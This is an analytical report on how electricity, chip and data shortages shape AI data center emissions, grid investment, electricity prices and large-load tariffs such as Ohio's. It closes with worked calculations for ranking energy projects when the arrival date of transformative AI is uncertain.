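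A shortage also stops some data centers from opening, so it can reduce AI's total emissions even if it makes AI's electricity dirtier. Suppose all the planned data centers would have used grid power at 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and those that still open during the shortage use turbines at 0.55 instead. Total emissions then rise only if more than 73% of the planned capacity opens (0.4 / 0.55). If half of the grid supply would have been clean, the threshold falls to 36% (0.2 / 0.55).

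Slower AI progress could also delay the use of AI to save energy. The IEA estimates that existing applications could save 13.5 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy use. But most of these applications run on small, specialized models that need little computing power. The energy companies the IEA surveyed named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier, which more electricity for data centers wouldn't fix.

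### What has been built or kept open

Few of the planned on-site gas plants have been built. The IEA used satellite images to track 63 of them, with a combined capacity of 50 GW. In February 2025 nearly 90% of that capacity had not reached site preparation, and a year later 75% still had not. Completed capacity stayed at about 5%, or 2.5 GW.

The IEA projected in April that data centers worldwide would be running 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas by 2030, enough to supply 9 to 20 GW of demand after allowing for spare turbines. If those data centers average 70% of full load, as the IEA assumes, and the plants emit 0.55 tonnes per megawatt-hour, emissions would be about 30 to 67 million tonnes a year. The range may now be too low, since US plans roughly doubled between the April and November reports.

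Utilities are also ordering gas turbines, and it is hard to say how many are for AI. US buyers ordered about 54 GW of turbines in 2025. The IEA could trace only about 10% of that capacity directly to data centers, but another 24 GW was for states where data centers use a lot of electricity or are growing fast. Data centers could therefore account for between a tenth and just over half of the orders, though the upper figure is surely too high because factories and other users are also adding demand in those states.

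Coal use rose in the United States in 2025 while it fell in China and India. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) attributes the rise to higher gas prices and the Trump administration's push to delay plant closures to meet data center demand. A 1 GW coal plant running at half its capacity emits about 4.4 million tonnes of CO2 each year its owner delays closing it. AI is responsible for only part of the extra emissions, since expensive gas would have kept some coal plants running anyway. US coal use should start falling again if owners close plants as planned.

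### How a gas plant outlasts the shortage

The IEA estimates that the full cost of on-site gas power is higher than the price large industrial customers pay for grid electricity in much of the United States. That price is as low as $60 per megawatt-hour in Texas and Louisiana. Developers pay more for on-site gas because an idle data center costs them far more than the turbines.

Once the plant is built, its owner may have little reason to switch to the grid when a connection arrives. With gas at $4 per million British thermal units and a 40% efficient turbine, fuel costs about $34 per megawatt-hour, and maintenance adds about $5. The owner has already paid for the turbines, so running them at $39 is cheaper than buying from the grid at $60.

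Some data center owners switch from their own gas turbines to the grid once they can connect. The largest data center to rely mainly on its own generation, in Tennessee, started with more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines. It scaled them back after getting a 150-megawatt grid connection and 150 megawatts of batteries. Other developers say they will keep their turbines only as backup. Developers who rent their turbines or can resell them have more reason to stop using them.

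Lifetime emissions depend more on whether owners switch to grid power when it becomes available than on the exact length of a brief shortage. If on-site turbines supply 1 GW for 30 years, a typical life for a gas plant, they emit about 145 million tonnes, a tenth of it during a three-year shortage. If the plant becomes a backup that runs 5% of the time after year three, its lifetime emissions are about 21 million tonnes. A rule that limits running hours once the grid connection arrives could therefore prevent most of the emissions without delaying the data center.

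### Whether technology companies make clean power cheaper

The optimistic view is that technology companies can make new clean sources cheaper, as Germany's subsidies did for solar panels in the 2000s. They have money, need steady power, and are willing to pay extra for the first plants. Manufacturers learn from building those plants, and later customers pay less.

How much this helps depends on how much of a technology already exists. Suppose the cost of solar falls 20% each time total capacity doubles, and the cost of small modular reactors (factory-built nuclear plants) falls 10%. The world already has more than 2,000 GW of solar, so another 100 GW would lower its cost by less than 2%. Growing from 1 GW of small reactors to 45 GW takes five and a half doublings, which would lower their cost by 44%. If developers build only 3 GW, the cost would fall by 15%. Even that isn't assured, because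 American reactors became more expensive as utilities built more of them in the 1970s and 1980s.

The table compares contracts with what was running or close to it, using the IEA's April 2026 figures.

| Source | Contracts with data center companies | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Solar, wind and other renewables | about 40% of all corporate purchase agreements signed in 2025 | Many plants running |
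| Existing nuclear plants | 7.1 GW from 2024 to early 2026 | Mostly firm, including an 835-megawatt restart at Three Mile Island planned for 2027 |
| Small modular reactors | 45 GW, mostly informal | First plants expected around 2030, without firm financing so far |
| Next-generation geothermal | several, including one by Meta for up to 150 megawatts | First commercial project due in 2026 or 2027 |
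| Batteries at data centers | not given | About 5 GW running in 2025, with 20 to 25 GW expected by 2030 |

Technology companies have helped to finance renewables. Their contracts cover a little under 240 terawatt-hours a year, equal to almost half of the electricity data centers use. The IEA estimates that data centers consume under 160 terawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year. The two figures measure different things, and some of the contracted plants may not be running yet, so counting contracts as current supply would overstate it.

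A contract with an existing nuclear plant often adds no clean electricity. In 2025, Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 megawatts from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, which was already running. Unless the contract keeps the plant open longer or pays for an expansion, the grid gains a large customer but no clean supply. If efficient gas plants make up the difference, they emit up to 6.7 million tonnes of CO2 a year, even though Amazon can count the electricity it buys as clean. Restarting the closed reactor at Three Mile Island, by contrast, does add clean supply.

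Deals for small reactors and new kinds of geothermal could lower costs most, but they had produced almost no electricity by the time of the IEA's report. The IEA warns that small reactors would suffer a serious setback if AI companies pulled back. For now, early purchases are a good reason to expect geothermal and long-lasting batteries to get cheaper. For small reactors, the first test will be whether companies turn the informal deals into financed construction.

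### Effects on electricity prices

Household electricity prices rose faster than general inflation between 2019 and 2025 in the European Union, Britain, South Korea and the United States. Data centers can't explain most of this increase. European prices often rose where demand was flat or falling, and the gas crisis of 2022 raised costs in many countries. US states with faster growth in demand generally didn't have larger price increases between 2019 and 2024, according to the IEA. Power plants and networks account for 40% to 60% of an electricity system's costs, and new customers help pay for them when the grid has spare capacity.

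On a crowded grid, the same customer forces expensive plants to run more often and new construction to start sooner. State averages can hide these local effects. Arshad describes a *Nature Energy* study in which Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centers raised wholesale prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and nearly 17% around Dallas. Wholesale power makes up 30% to 50% of a household bill, so if suppliers passed on the whole increase, bills would rise by about 6% to 10% in the Bay Area and 5% to 9% around Dallas.

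Feng and You also estimated that data centers paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused across four grids. They found that the burden was heaviest for poorer and rural households.

Prices can rise before a data center opens. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available, and the price reached the regulatory cap in the last two auctions before the IEA's April report. PJM's independent market monitor named expected data center demand as a key cause. The IEA also points to slow connections for new power plants and a rule change that gave some gas plants less credit for their capacity. Some of the expected demand may come from duplicate requests, in which case customers are paying for capacity that nobody will use.

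In March 2026, the IEA found that Texas prices for power to be delivered in future years were roughly flat through 2030. Traders apparently expected new solar, wind and batteries to keep up with demand. This is compatible with Feng and You's estimate for Dallas, because data centers could already have raised prices to the level where traders expected them to stay.

Regulators or utilities in 24 states have approved or proposed deposits, minimum bills and exit fees for large users. These charges protect utilities from losses if a data center closes or never opens. The IEA is less sure that they protect households, since few states require data centers to pay the full cost of their service.

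### Heat pumps, electric cars and industry

Heat pumps, electric cars and electric industrial equipment cut emissions by replacing fossil fuels, but they need the same grids as data centers. There is little sign that data centers are slowing this shift worldwide. *IEA* (Evans 2026), an article for Carbon Brief, reports that the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz has led many countries to adopt electrification to secure their energy supply. The head of the International Energy Agency told Evans that the crisis was "turbocharging" the change.

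The conflict is more serious on crowded local grids. A factory replacing a gas furnace with an electric one may need a new high-voltage connection, just as a data center does. Data centers often reserve more capacity than they use, especially while still installing equipment, and that can block other customers. Most households already have a connection, so the shortage is more likely to affect them through higher prices.

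If electricity prices rose 10% and gas prices stayed the same, heat pumps would save households less money, but for many households the cheaper option between a heat pump and a gas furnace would not change. A heat pump that delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity is cheaper to run than a 90% efficient gas furnace if electricity costs less than 3.3 times as much as gas per unit of energy. The 10% rise would therefore make the heat pump more expensive to run only where electricity previously cost between 3 and 3.3 times as much as gas.

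An electricity shortage could still add a lot to emissions if it kept many people from switching to electric cars. A typical American gasoline car emits about 4.6 tonnes of CO2 a year. An electric one uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours a year, which causes 1.4 tonnes of emissions if the power comes from efficient gas plants. The electricity used by a 1 GW data center could instead run 2.5 million electric cars, which would avoid 8 million tonnes a year if they replaced gasoline cars. If the data center prevented even a tenth of those replacements, it would add 0.8 million tonnes a year, nearly a quarter of its own emissions when powered by efficient gas.

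Flexible data centers could avoid much of this competition. The IEA found that existing electricity systems have room for all the data center capacity it expects through 2035 if data centers can cut their demand during 0.1% to 1% of the hours in a year.

### What has happened to companies' climate pledges

The largest technology companies made their climate pledges before the AI boom. Microsoft promised to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, Google to reach net-zero emissions by 2030, and Amazon to reach net zero by 2040. Microsoft and Google had moved further from those goals even before the power shortage became severe. Google reported in 2024 that its emissions had risen 48% since 2019, and Microsoft reported in 2025 that its emissions had risen 23% since 2020.

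Accounting rules make progress look better than it is. A company that buys as much solar power over a year as its data centers use can report no emissions from purchased electricity, even if gas plants supply those data centers every night. Google aims to match its use with clean power in every hour, which is much harder because doing so requires nuclear, geothermal or storage for the hours without sun or wind.

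On-site gas is harder to reconcile with a pledge. If a company owns the turbines, their emissions count as its own, and a solar contract elsewhere doesn't cancel them under the usual accounting rules. Google reported total emissions of 14.3 million tonnes for 2023, so running a single 1 GW data center on its own turbines would add about a third to that total. Direct emissions, and whether clean power contracts lead to new plants, are therefore better checks on a pledge than the headline percentage of "renewable" electricity, which reveals little about either.

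### If the shortage lasts three years or fifteen

Suppose that each year during the shortage, developers install enough on-site turbines to meet another 4 GW of steady demand. That pace is consistent with the IEA's range for 2030. Each plant lasts 30 years. When the shortage ends, it either keeps running full-time or becomes a backup used 5% of the time. The table shows total emissions in billions of tonnes of CO2.

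| Shortage | Plants keep running full-time | Plants become backup |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 15 years, with new gas plants only in the first 5 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 15 years, with new gas plants every year | 8.7 | 2.6 |

A three-year shortage can cause more emissions than a fifteen-year one if its gas plants keep running after it ends. The totals here don't subtract the emissions the data centers would have caused on grid power. If efficient gas plants on the grid would have powered them for the whole period, the extra emissions are about a quarter of the totals for plants that keep running.

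The length of the shortage matters more for new clean sources. Small reactors won't arrive until around 2030, so they couldn't help with a shortage that ended in 2029, and companies might drop the informal deals. A fifteen-year shortage would leave time to build several rounds of reactors and geothermal plants, as well as new power lines, so early purchases could lower costs substantially.

But gas turbines could also become easier to get during a long shortage. GE Vernova plans to raise its yearly turbine output to 24 GW by 2028, and Siemens Energy plans to reach 30 GW between 2028 and 2030. Both expansions are due before small reactors are likely to be available in large numbers. Without limits on emissions or firm commitments to buy clean power, developers could keep choosing gas for most of the fifteen years.

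Even a brief electricity shortage can affect households for years. Someone who buys a gas furnace because electricity is expensive in 2028 will probably still be using it in the 2040s. Prices might also stay high after a three-year shortage if utilities built plants and lines that customers still have to pay for. Over fifteen years, new supply has time to ease the shortage, and bills would depend more on how regulators divide the cost of that supply between data centers and other customers.

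## What a chip or data shortage does to power demand and grid investment

Utilities have to start building power plants and lines years before a data center uses them. If chips or training data run short in the meantime, the new capacity may open before anyone needs it. How much would sit idle depends on how closely power demand follows chip supply.

### From chip growth to power growth

The power that a year's new AI chips need is their total computing power divided by how much computing they do per watt. The growth rates divide in the same way:

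growth in new power demand = growth in new computing power / growth in chip efficiency

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If chips become 1.28 times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI assumed in its 2024 study, the electric power needed for new chips grows 2.5 / 1.28 = 1.95-fold a year. If a chip shortage holds growth in new computing power to 1.5-fold a year, the electric power needed grows only 1.17-fold a year.

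The 1.28 figure is a long-run average and is probably too low for a forecast made now. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a faster rate for the best chips, and Epoch AI was still using it in 2026. Two rough checks also point to a rate above 1.28:

- OpenAI's data center power tripled each year in 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold, according to Epoch AI. That implies a gain of about 1.33-fold a year.
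- The record computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record power capacity every ten. That implies about 1.43-fold.

The table shows how large yearly additions to power demand would be after four years, as a multiple of today's. The middle row shows the growth a lasting memory shortage might allow.

| Yearly growth in new computing power | Efficiency grows 1.28-fold | Efficiency grows 1.4-fold |
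|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 14.6 | 10.2 |
| 2-fold | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.9 | 1.3 |

A forecaster can convert these multiples into gigawatts by starting from Epoch AI's estimate that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW, including cooling and other equipment. If the chips sold in 2025 account for half of that and efficiency grows 1.4-fold a year, the 2.5-fold trend would add about 150 GW in 2029 alone. That is nearly as much as the 177 GW that Rystad Energy expects for all US data centers by the end of that year. Electricity would limit AI well before then, so no utility should plan for the top row.

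In the bottom row, new chips would add about 20 GW of demand in 2029. If no chips were retired, total demand would still more than triple in four years, from 30 GW to about 100 GW. The 1.07-fold growth applies to yearly additions, and mistakenly applying it to total demand would give only about 40 GW in 2029.

Better software may not lower these figures much. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025) suggests that improved algorithms and training methods could cut AI's electricity use below earlier expectations. But when chips are scarce, a company that needs fewer of them for one task will probably use the rest for another. Scarcity also gives companies a reason to keep old, inefficient chips running longer.

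The cost of a wrong forecast depends on how long the extra capacity sits idle. Suppose a utility connects 1 GW of AI data centers this year and expects the computing power it adds each year to keep doubling, while efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year. It would build another 10.5 GW over the next four years. If a chip shortage limits growth in those annual additions to 1.5-fold, its customers would need only 4.8 GW of that by then, and would not need all of it until about 7.7 years from now. The last of the capacity would sit idle for almost four years while its owner paid interest on it. If AI companies stopped expanding or went elsewhere, the unused capacity would become a stranded asset (one built for demand that never comes).

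### Why a data shortage could move demand either way

Large pretraining runs are the obvious thing to stop if text runs out, but they use less power than is often assumed. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, shows that final training runs took less than 25% of research and development compute at each of three developers. If research and development uses 60% of a developer's compute, final runs use at most 15%, so ending them would cut the developer's power demand by at most 15%.

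A data shortage could also raise power demand, because most substitutes for text use more compute. Relying on synthetic data, for example, might double the compute a training run takes, which would increase power demand by up to 15%.

The effect on customers could be larger than either of these. If models stopped improving, businesses might put off using them, and investors might stop paying for new data centers. But companies could keep finding uses for existing models. Most of the compute would then go to inference, which is harder for a crowded grid to serve because companies can't easily interrupt it.

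Nobody has good evidence on which of these effects would be larger, so it seems reasonable for a power forecast to keep its central estimate and widen the range.

### Who pays for unused plants and lines

If a chip or data shortage keeps a data center from opening, who pays for the power plants built to serve it depends on who built them. A regulated utility charges its customers for the investments that regulators approve, plus a return, so it spreads the cost over its other customers unless regulators refuse to allow it. An independent power company sells at market prices and can't bill customers for an unneeded plant, so its shareholders and lenders take the loss.

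Suppose a utility raises its yearly fixed costs by 20% to serve data centers that would increase its electricity sales by 25%. If all of them open, the fixed cost per unit sold falls by 4%. If only half of them open, it rises by about 7%, and if none open, it rises by 20%. Fixed costs are roughly half of a typical bill, so bills would change by about half as much.

The clearest risk to households is having to pay for transmission lines. The research firm Wood Mackenzie found that US grid operators are planning close to $100 billion of transmission investment and that much of the cost could fall on all existing customers, according to ITPro's *Data center industry faces ticking power time bomb*.

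A chip or data shortage looks less likely to leave power plants unused in some regions. ITPro reports that PJM has 78 GW of committed data center load but only 36 GW of new generation in its pipeline, so more than half of that load could disappear before the new generation exceeded what remained. In Texas, power sells for $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour, but a new gas plant needs to earn $78 to $100, so few investors will build one there without a customer already signed up.

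Utilities have started asking for proof that customers are real. Developers have requested 1,066 GW of grid connections across the country, and Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to serving about 28% of that, according to TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?*. Exelon, which owns utilities in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, began requiring financial security from developers. The data center load it considered highly probable then fell from 18 GW to about 11 GW in roughly half a year.

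Exelon left its $41 billion investment plan unchanged. The plan may cover work that is needed anyway, such as replacing old equipment. But utilities earn a return on what they build, so they have little reason to cut a plan when forecast demand falls. Regulators should therefore ask what the money is still needed for.

### How minimum payments shift the risk

A large-load tariff is a set of prices and contract terms for customers who use a lot of power. Most new ones make customers pay for part of the capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it. Ohio's is a useful example because its terms are public and several groups have disputed them.

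The state's utility commission approved the tariff in July 2025 for AEP Ohio, the state's largest electric utility. It covers new data center loads above 25 megawatts, and AEP Ohio adds together the loads of affiliated companies so that a developer can't avoid it by splitting a project. The main terms are:

- **Minimum charge.** The customer pays for up to 85% of its contracted capacity, compared with 65% under the earlier tariff, according to the law firm Vorys.
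- **Length.** The customer has up to four years to increase its load, followed by at least eight years of service.
- **Collateral.** Companies without strong credit ratings and large cash reserves have to post more of it.
- **Exit.** Five years after the ramp-up ends, a customer can leave by paying 36 months of minimum charges, as Power Magazine describes. It can also assign up to 25% of its load to another data center.

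For example, a data center might contract for 1,000 megawatts but have chips for only 400. It would pay for 850, so each megawatt it used would cost 2.1 times the normal charge. Other customers would cover the cost of the remaining 150 megawatts, instead of the 600 they would cover if the data center paid only for what it used.

A customer with a four-year ramp-up saves almost nothing by leaving early. The earliest exit is at the end of year nine, and the exit fee is three more years of minimum charges, which covers the rest of the twelve-year contract.

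A power line lasts much longer than twelve years, though, so someone else has to use it or pay for it for decades after the contract ends. If the line costs the same each year for 40 years, and the minimum charges average half their full level during the ramp-up, the contract covers about a fifth of the line's cost. The real share would be somewhat higher, because utilities recover more of the cost in the early years.

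Transferring capacity helps when a single company is late. AEP Ohio allows transfers only if they leave no stranded cost with other customers, or if the company giving up the capacity pays that cost. But in a general chip shortage, most data centers would have capacity to give up and few would want more. The same shortage could bankrupt weaker developers, and their collateral would then be needed to cover what they owe.

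These charges are hardest on data centers that are still filling up. The consulting firm E3's *Large Load Tariff Whitepaper* (2026) compares bills for identical loads and finds that minimum charges can make the ramp-up period expensive, while bills under tariffs without them follow actual use. A chip shortage would lengthen the ramp-up, so developers who expect a shortage should reserve less capacity.

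Critics in Ohio dislike the tariff for different reasons. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) argues that the tariff will drive data centers to other states and that the Ohio Supreme Court should overturn it. Ohio does risk losing data centers, but the risk shrinks as utilities in other states adopt similar terms, which most of the utilities in Nieboer's comparison have already done.

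Manufacturers fear that the tariff will raise everyone's costs. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) says the association's expert testified that the tariff could create "several billion dollars in new costs to customers", and notes that AEP said contract minimums had raised its revenue. The tariff is meant to raise revenue from data centers, so the higher revenue doesn't show that other customers lose. According to Power Magazine, AEP Ohio must record any transmission costs it over-collects as money it owes, with interest. Whether households benefit depends on regulators making it pay that money back.

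### Two earlier forecasting errors

In May 1999, Forbes published an article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills called "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints it along with the argument it started. Huber and Mills claimed that it took about a pound of coal to create, store and move 2 megabytes of data. At that rate, a 5-megabyte photo would need two and a half pounds of coal.

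The paper behind the article put the internet's share of US electricity at 8% in 1998 and forecast 50% in 2008, according to RMI, an energy research organization. A group funded by the coal industry had commissioned the paper. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the calculations and concluded that the 8% estimate was about eight times too high. The individual errors Koomey found were all overestimates, by factors of 4 to 25.

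The forecast was far too high. Data centers used only about 2% of American electricity in 2010, although that figure leaves out home and office computers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Digital economy increases emissions* still defends Mills, saying he got the "last laugh" in the debate over whether digital technology raises electricity use. He was right that it could, but that would not have helped a utility that had built for digital technology to reach half of all demand by 2008.

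Today's estimates start from better data than Huber and Mills had. They guessed how many devices there were and how much power those devices used, while Epoch AI counts chips from company accounts and multiplies that count by the chips' rated power. In *AI data center energy in 2026*, Mytton finds that the main estimates of past data center use now broadly agree, and that the uncertainty is now about which constraint will determine how much of the projected demand materializes.

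Koomey told Latitude Media that people forecasting power demand usually use Nvidia's projected sales as their growth forecast. If Nvidia can't get enough memory chips to meet those projections, the power forecasts will be too high as well.

Companies overbuilt gas plants in the United States during the same period, adding roughly 250 GW between 2000 and 2010. Many expected fast demand growth and cheap gas in newly competitive electricity markets, but demand grew more slowly and gas cost more than they expected. In 2005, the efficient combined-cycle plants ran at only about 35% of capacity. NRG and Mirant went bankrupt in 2003, and Calpine did in 2005. Because the builders were mostly independent power companies, investors took much of the loss.

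The plants became useful once shale drilling made gas cheap after 2008. By 2015 the combined-cycle plants were running at about 56% of capacity, often in place of coal. An observer who called them stranded in 2005 would have called them a large part of the reason US emissions had fallen by 2015.

Gas construction is now much slower than it was then. ITPro reports that the country added only 4 GW a year from 2023 to 2025, and that Wood Mackenzie thinks meeting projected demand would take 16.4 GW a year through 2035. A surplus as large as the last one would require a large increase in construction, which has barely begun.

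### Whether spare capacity would help electrification

If a utility builds lines and substations for a data center that doesn't open, they can serve almost anyone nearby. A factory that wants to replace a gas furnace with an electric one, or a depot that charges electric trucks, could connect years sooner. New solar and wind farms could use the same lines. However, a line to a remote campus does little for a crowded city.

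Spare gas plants could cut emissions or add to them, depending on what they replace. An efficient 1 GW gas plant that runs all year avoids about 5.3 million tonnes of CO2 if it replaces coal, but adds about 3.5 million tonnes if it replaces wind and solar farms that companies would otherwise have built. In the 2000s, there was a lot of coal power for gas plants to replace. The United States burns much less coal now, so spare gas plants are more likely to add to emissions than they were then.

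Spare plants also make new clean power harder to finance. Their owners will run them whenever the electricity price covers fuel and maintenance, which holds prices down. A new solar farm has to recover its whole cost from those lower prices.

Higher bills would also discourage electrification, but only slightly. In the example above, where half of the expected data centers open, bills rise by 3% or 4%, too little to change most households' choice of heating.

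Spare power lines would probably help electrification, while spare gas plants would mostly delay clean power. Gas plants may not have that effect in places that still burn a lot of coal, or if they run only as occasional backup.

### What the memory shortage does to other industries

A shortage of AI chips affects other buyers long before it affects the grid, because memory makers switch capacity from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory. Micron has estimated that high-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory. The 288 gigabytes on one Nvidia B300 therefore displace about 860 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 54 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. A data center with 100,000 of these chips displaces the memory for more than 5 million laptops.

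Makers of phones, computers, cars and game consoles have to pay more, put less memory in each product, or sell fewer products. Makers of cheap products suffer most, since memory is a larger part of their costs and their profit margins are thinner. The harm should ease when new memory factories open, or sooner if AI companies cut their orders.

Grid and clean energy equipment mostly comes from different factories than AI chips and memory do. Transformers are made largely of steel and copper, and solar cells and batteries have their own production lines. Inverters, which convert the output of solar panels and batteries for the grid, need power chips and simple controllers that manufacturers usually make in older fabs. This equipment uses little memory. Electric cars use more, for screens and driver assistance, so they are the part of the energy transition most exposed to the memory shortage.

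Data centers compete with clean energy projects for transformers, switchgear and batteries. A chip shortage could help those projects if it led developers to postpone data centers before ordering that equipment. It would help much less if developers kept building and waited for the chips. Gigawatt-scale data centers take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so a developer who learns of a chip shortage halfway through may already have the transformers on site.

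## Choosing energy, climate and infrastructure work under an uncertain date

A power line that a funder helps start in late 2026 may not carry electricity until 2036. If transformative AI arrives before then, much of the line's purpose might no longer matter, and a program that insulates homes by 2028 might have been a better use of the money. A funder can use a short calculation to compare the value of the two projects for a given chance that transformative AI arrives that early.

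### The expected-benefit rule

For each year, multiply the project's benefit by the chance that transformative AI has not yet made that benefit moot. Then add up the years:

expected benefit = b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃ + …

Here b is the benefit in a given year and S is the chance that the benefit still matters that year. If transformative AI has the same chance p of arriving each year, S in year t is (1 − p)^t.

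Suppose two projects cost the same and each yields one unit of benefit a year while it operates. A power line operates from year 10 to year 49, and an efficiency program from year 2 to year 11.

| Yearly chance of arrival | Median wait | Power line | Efficiency program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 40 | 10 |
| 3% | 23 years | 17.3 | 8.2 |
| 5% | 14 years | 10.4 | 7.2 |
| 10% | 7 years | 3.4 | 5.3 |

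If transformative AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, the line is worth more than twice as much as the program. At 10%, the program is worth more, because the line has only a 35% chance of opening before AI arrives. The two are worth the same at about 7% a year, which corresponds to a median wait of nine to ten years for AI.

### Planning for a range of dates

Few people who study when transformative AI will arrive would commit to a single yearly probability. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that experts disagree so much that everyone should plan for a wide range of dates. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

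A funder who is unsure of the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives should work out each project's benefit at each plausible chance, then average the benefits. If 3% and 10% are equally likely, the line is worth 10.4 on average and the program 6.8. Using the average chance of 6.5% instead gives 7.3 and 6.6, which hides most of the line's advantage. Long-lived projects do so well when AI is late that even a moderate chance of a late arrival greatly raises their average benefit.

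The same thing happens with forecasts that sound very short. Ord reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but puts a 24% chance on 2037 or later and about 10% on dates more than 25 years away. If the chance of such AI arriving were constant from year to year, with the same four-year median, the line would be worth 1.1 and the program 3.7. Interpolating between Kokotajlo's actual percentages gives each a value between 4 and 5.

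Ord also recommends hedging toward early dates, since the world is least prepared for them. His advice is for people trying to make the arrival of AI go well, and it applies poorly to energy work because a power line doesn't become more useful when AI comes sooner. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of each scenario from the impact a strategy would have in it. An energy funder needs to estimate both, and for most energy projects the impact is larger when AI arrives late.

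### What a shortage changes

A shortage that delays AI by a fixed time raises the value of both projects by the same percentage. If AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a one-year delay adds 11%, raising the line's value to 3.8 and the program's to 5.9. The plausible chip and power shortages estimated earlier would delay AI by roughly six months to a year, which is no reason to switch from one project to the other.

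A slowdown that permanently cut the yearly chance from 10% to 5%, however, would make the line the better choice, by 10.4 to 7.2.

Treating the slowdown as certain would overstate the case for the line. Suppose there is a 10% chance that investors stop paying for larger systems, which would cut the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving from 10% to 3%. A funder who assumes this will happen would value the line at twice as much as the program. Weighting the two cases by their probability gives 4.8 for the line and 5.6 for the program. The line is worth more only if the chance of the slowdown is above about 17%.

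Funders can also count one delay twice, by adding it to a forecast that already allows for it. If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a two-year delay raises the value of later benefits by 23%, but counting the delay twice makes the increase 52%. Both projects then look too good compared with spending that helps people this year.

A funder assessing a large grid reform might inconsistently assume that transformative AI will arrive late because electricity is short, then credit the reform with ending the shortage. If the reform works that well, the funder should value its benefits using an earlier arrival date.

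### Whether benefits end when AI arrives

The rule above assumes that a project is worth nothing after transformative AI arrives. That is reasonable if AI causes a catastrophe, or if it quickly produces something much better than what the project built. But a power line can carry electricity from any source, and an economy full of AI may need far more electricity. AI might also take years to change much in poor countries.

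A small change to this assumption can reverse the ranking. If a project keeps a fraction r of its yearly benefit after arrival, each year's multiplier becomes S + r(1 − S). Even at a 10% yearly chance of arrival, the line overtakes the efficiency program once r passes about 6%. With r at 25%, the line is worth 12.6 and the program 6.5. If a funder also discounts future benefits by 3% a year, the line is worth more only if r is above about 21%, which is still a fairly low threshold.

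Avoided emissions are harder to judge. A tonne of CO2 kept out of the air in 2028 stays out whatever happens to AI, but most of the harm it would have done lies decades ahead. Suppose that harm would be spread evenly over years 10 to 109, and that transformative AI would end it, perhaps by making carbon removal very cheap. If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, avoiding the tonne keeps only about 3% of its value, compared with 23% if the yearly chance is 3%.

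This weakens the case for quick emissions cuts as a response to early AI. The efficiency program lowers bills and local air pollution within a few years, but its effect on the climate comes as late as that of any other emissions cut. If AI doesn't end the harm from climate change, each tonne of avoided emissions keeps its full value.

### Kinds of work under each shortage

The ratings below are judgments based on when benefits start and whether they depend on data centers buying the power. A data shortage could raise or lower demand for power, so work that depends on that demand gets an uncertain rating.

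| Kind of work | Benefits start | Electricity shortage | Chip shortage | Data shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitting reform | a few years after a law passes | strong | good | good |
| Transmission for many users | in about 10 years | strong, but late | good | good |
| Transmission for one campus | in about 10 years | strong, but late | weak | uncertain |
| Flexible data centers | within about 2 years | strong | weak | uncertain |
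| Clean firm power | around 2030 or later | good | weak if buyers withdraw | uncertain |
| Efficiency standards for buildings and appliances | as people replace equipment | strong | good | good |
| Adaptation | from months to decades | good | good | good |

Permitting reform, efficiency standards and adaptation do well in all three cases. Transmission also does well if many customers share the line and the funder either expects transformative AI to arrive late or thinks the line will stay useful after it arrives.

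*Robust to Risk* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a report by the charity Founders Pledge, estimates that permitting reform could cut emissions by about 2.8 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent through 2035, roughly three quarters of its near-term estimate for the Inflation Reduction Act, the main US climate law. The report discounts work that depends on new federal legislation by 43% (range 20% to 60%), which would leave 1.6 billion tonnes.

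The estimate depends on clean projects far outnumbering fossil ones in the connection queues. Large environmental groups opposed an earlier deal because it would also have made some fossil fuel projects easier to build. Ackva and colleagues think opposing it was a serious mistake. The groups' objection is stronger now because of the gas plants planned for data centers. A reform limited to power lines and grid connections would avoid some of the problem, though it might win fewer Republican votes.

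If chips ran short instead, faster permits would still help, because solar and wind farms not needed for data centers could replace older coal and gas plants.

**Efficiency standards.** More efficient buildings and appliances free grid capacity and save households money even if no data center opens. But Ackva and colleagues warn against using up political support on small gains, such as those from phasing out home appliances faster. Standards for data centers may save little energy, because companies can use the savings to run more chips. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University propose prizes for doing more AI work with less energy and water, and standard reporting of data center consumption. The reporting would be useful under any shortage, since bad data is one reason utilities build too much.

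**Adaptation.** Cutting emissions now will barely change the weather of the early 2030s. Heat warnings, flood defenses and hardier crops can reduce the damage that happens before transformative AI arrives, so they are a better choice than emissions cuts if it is expected soon. But a sea wall finished in 2040, like the power line, would come too late if AI arrives before then.

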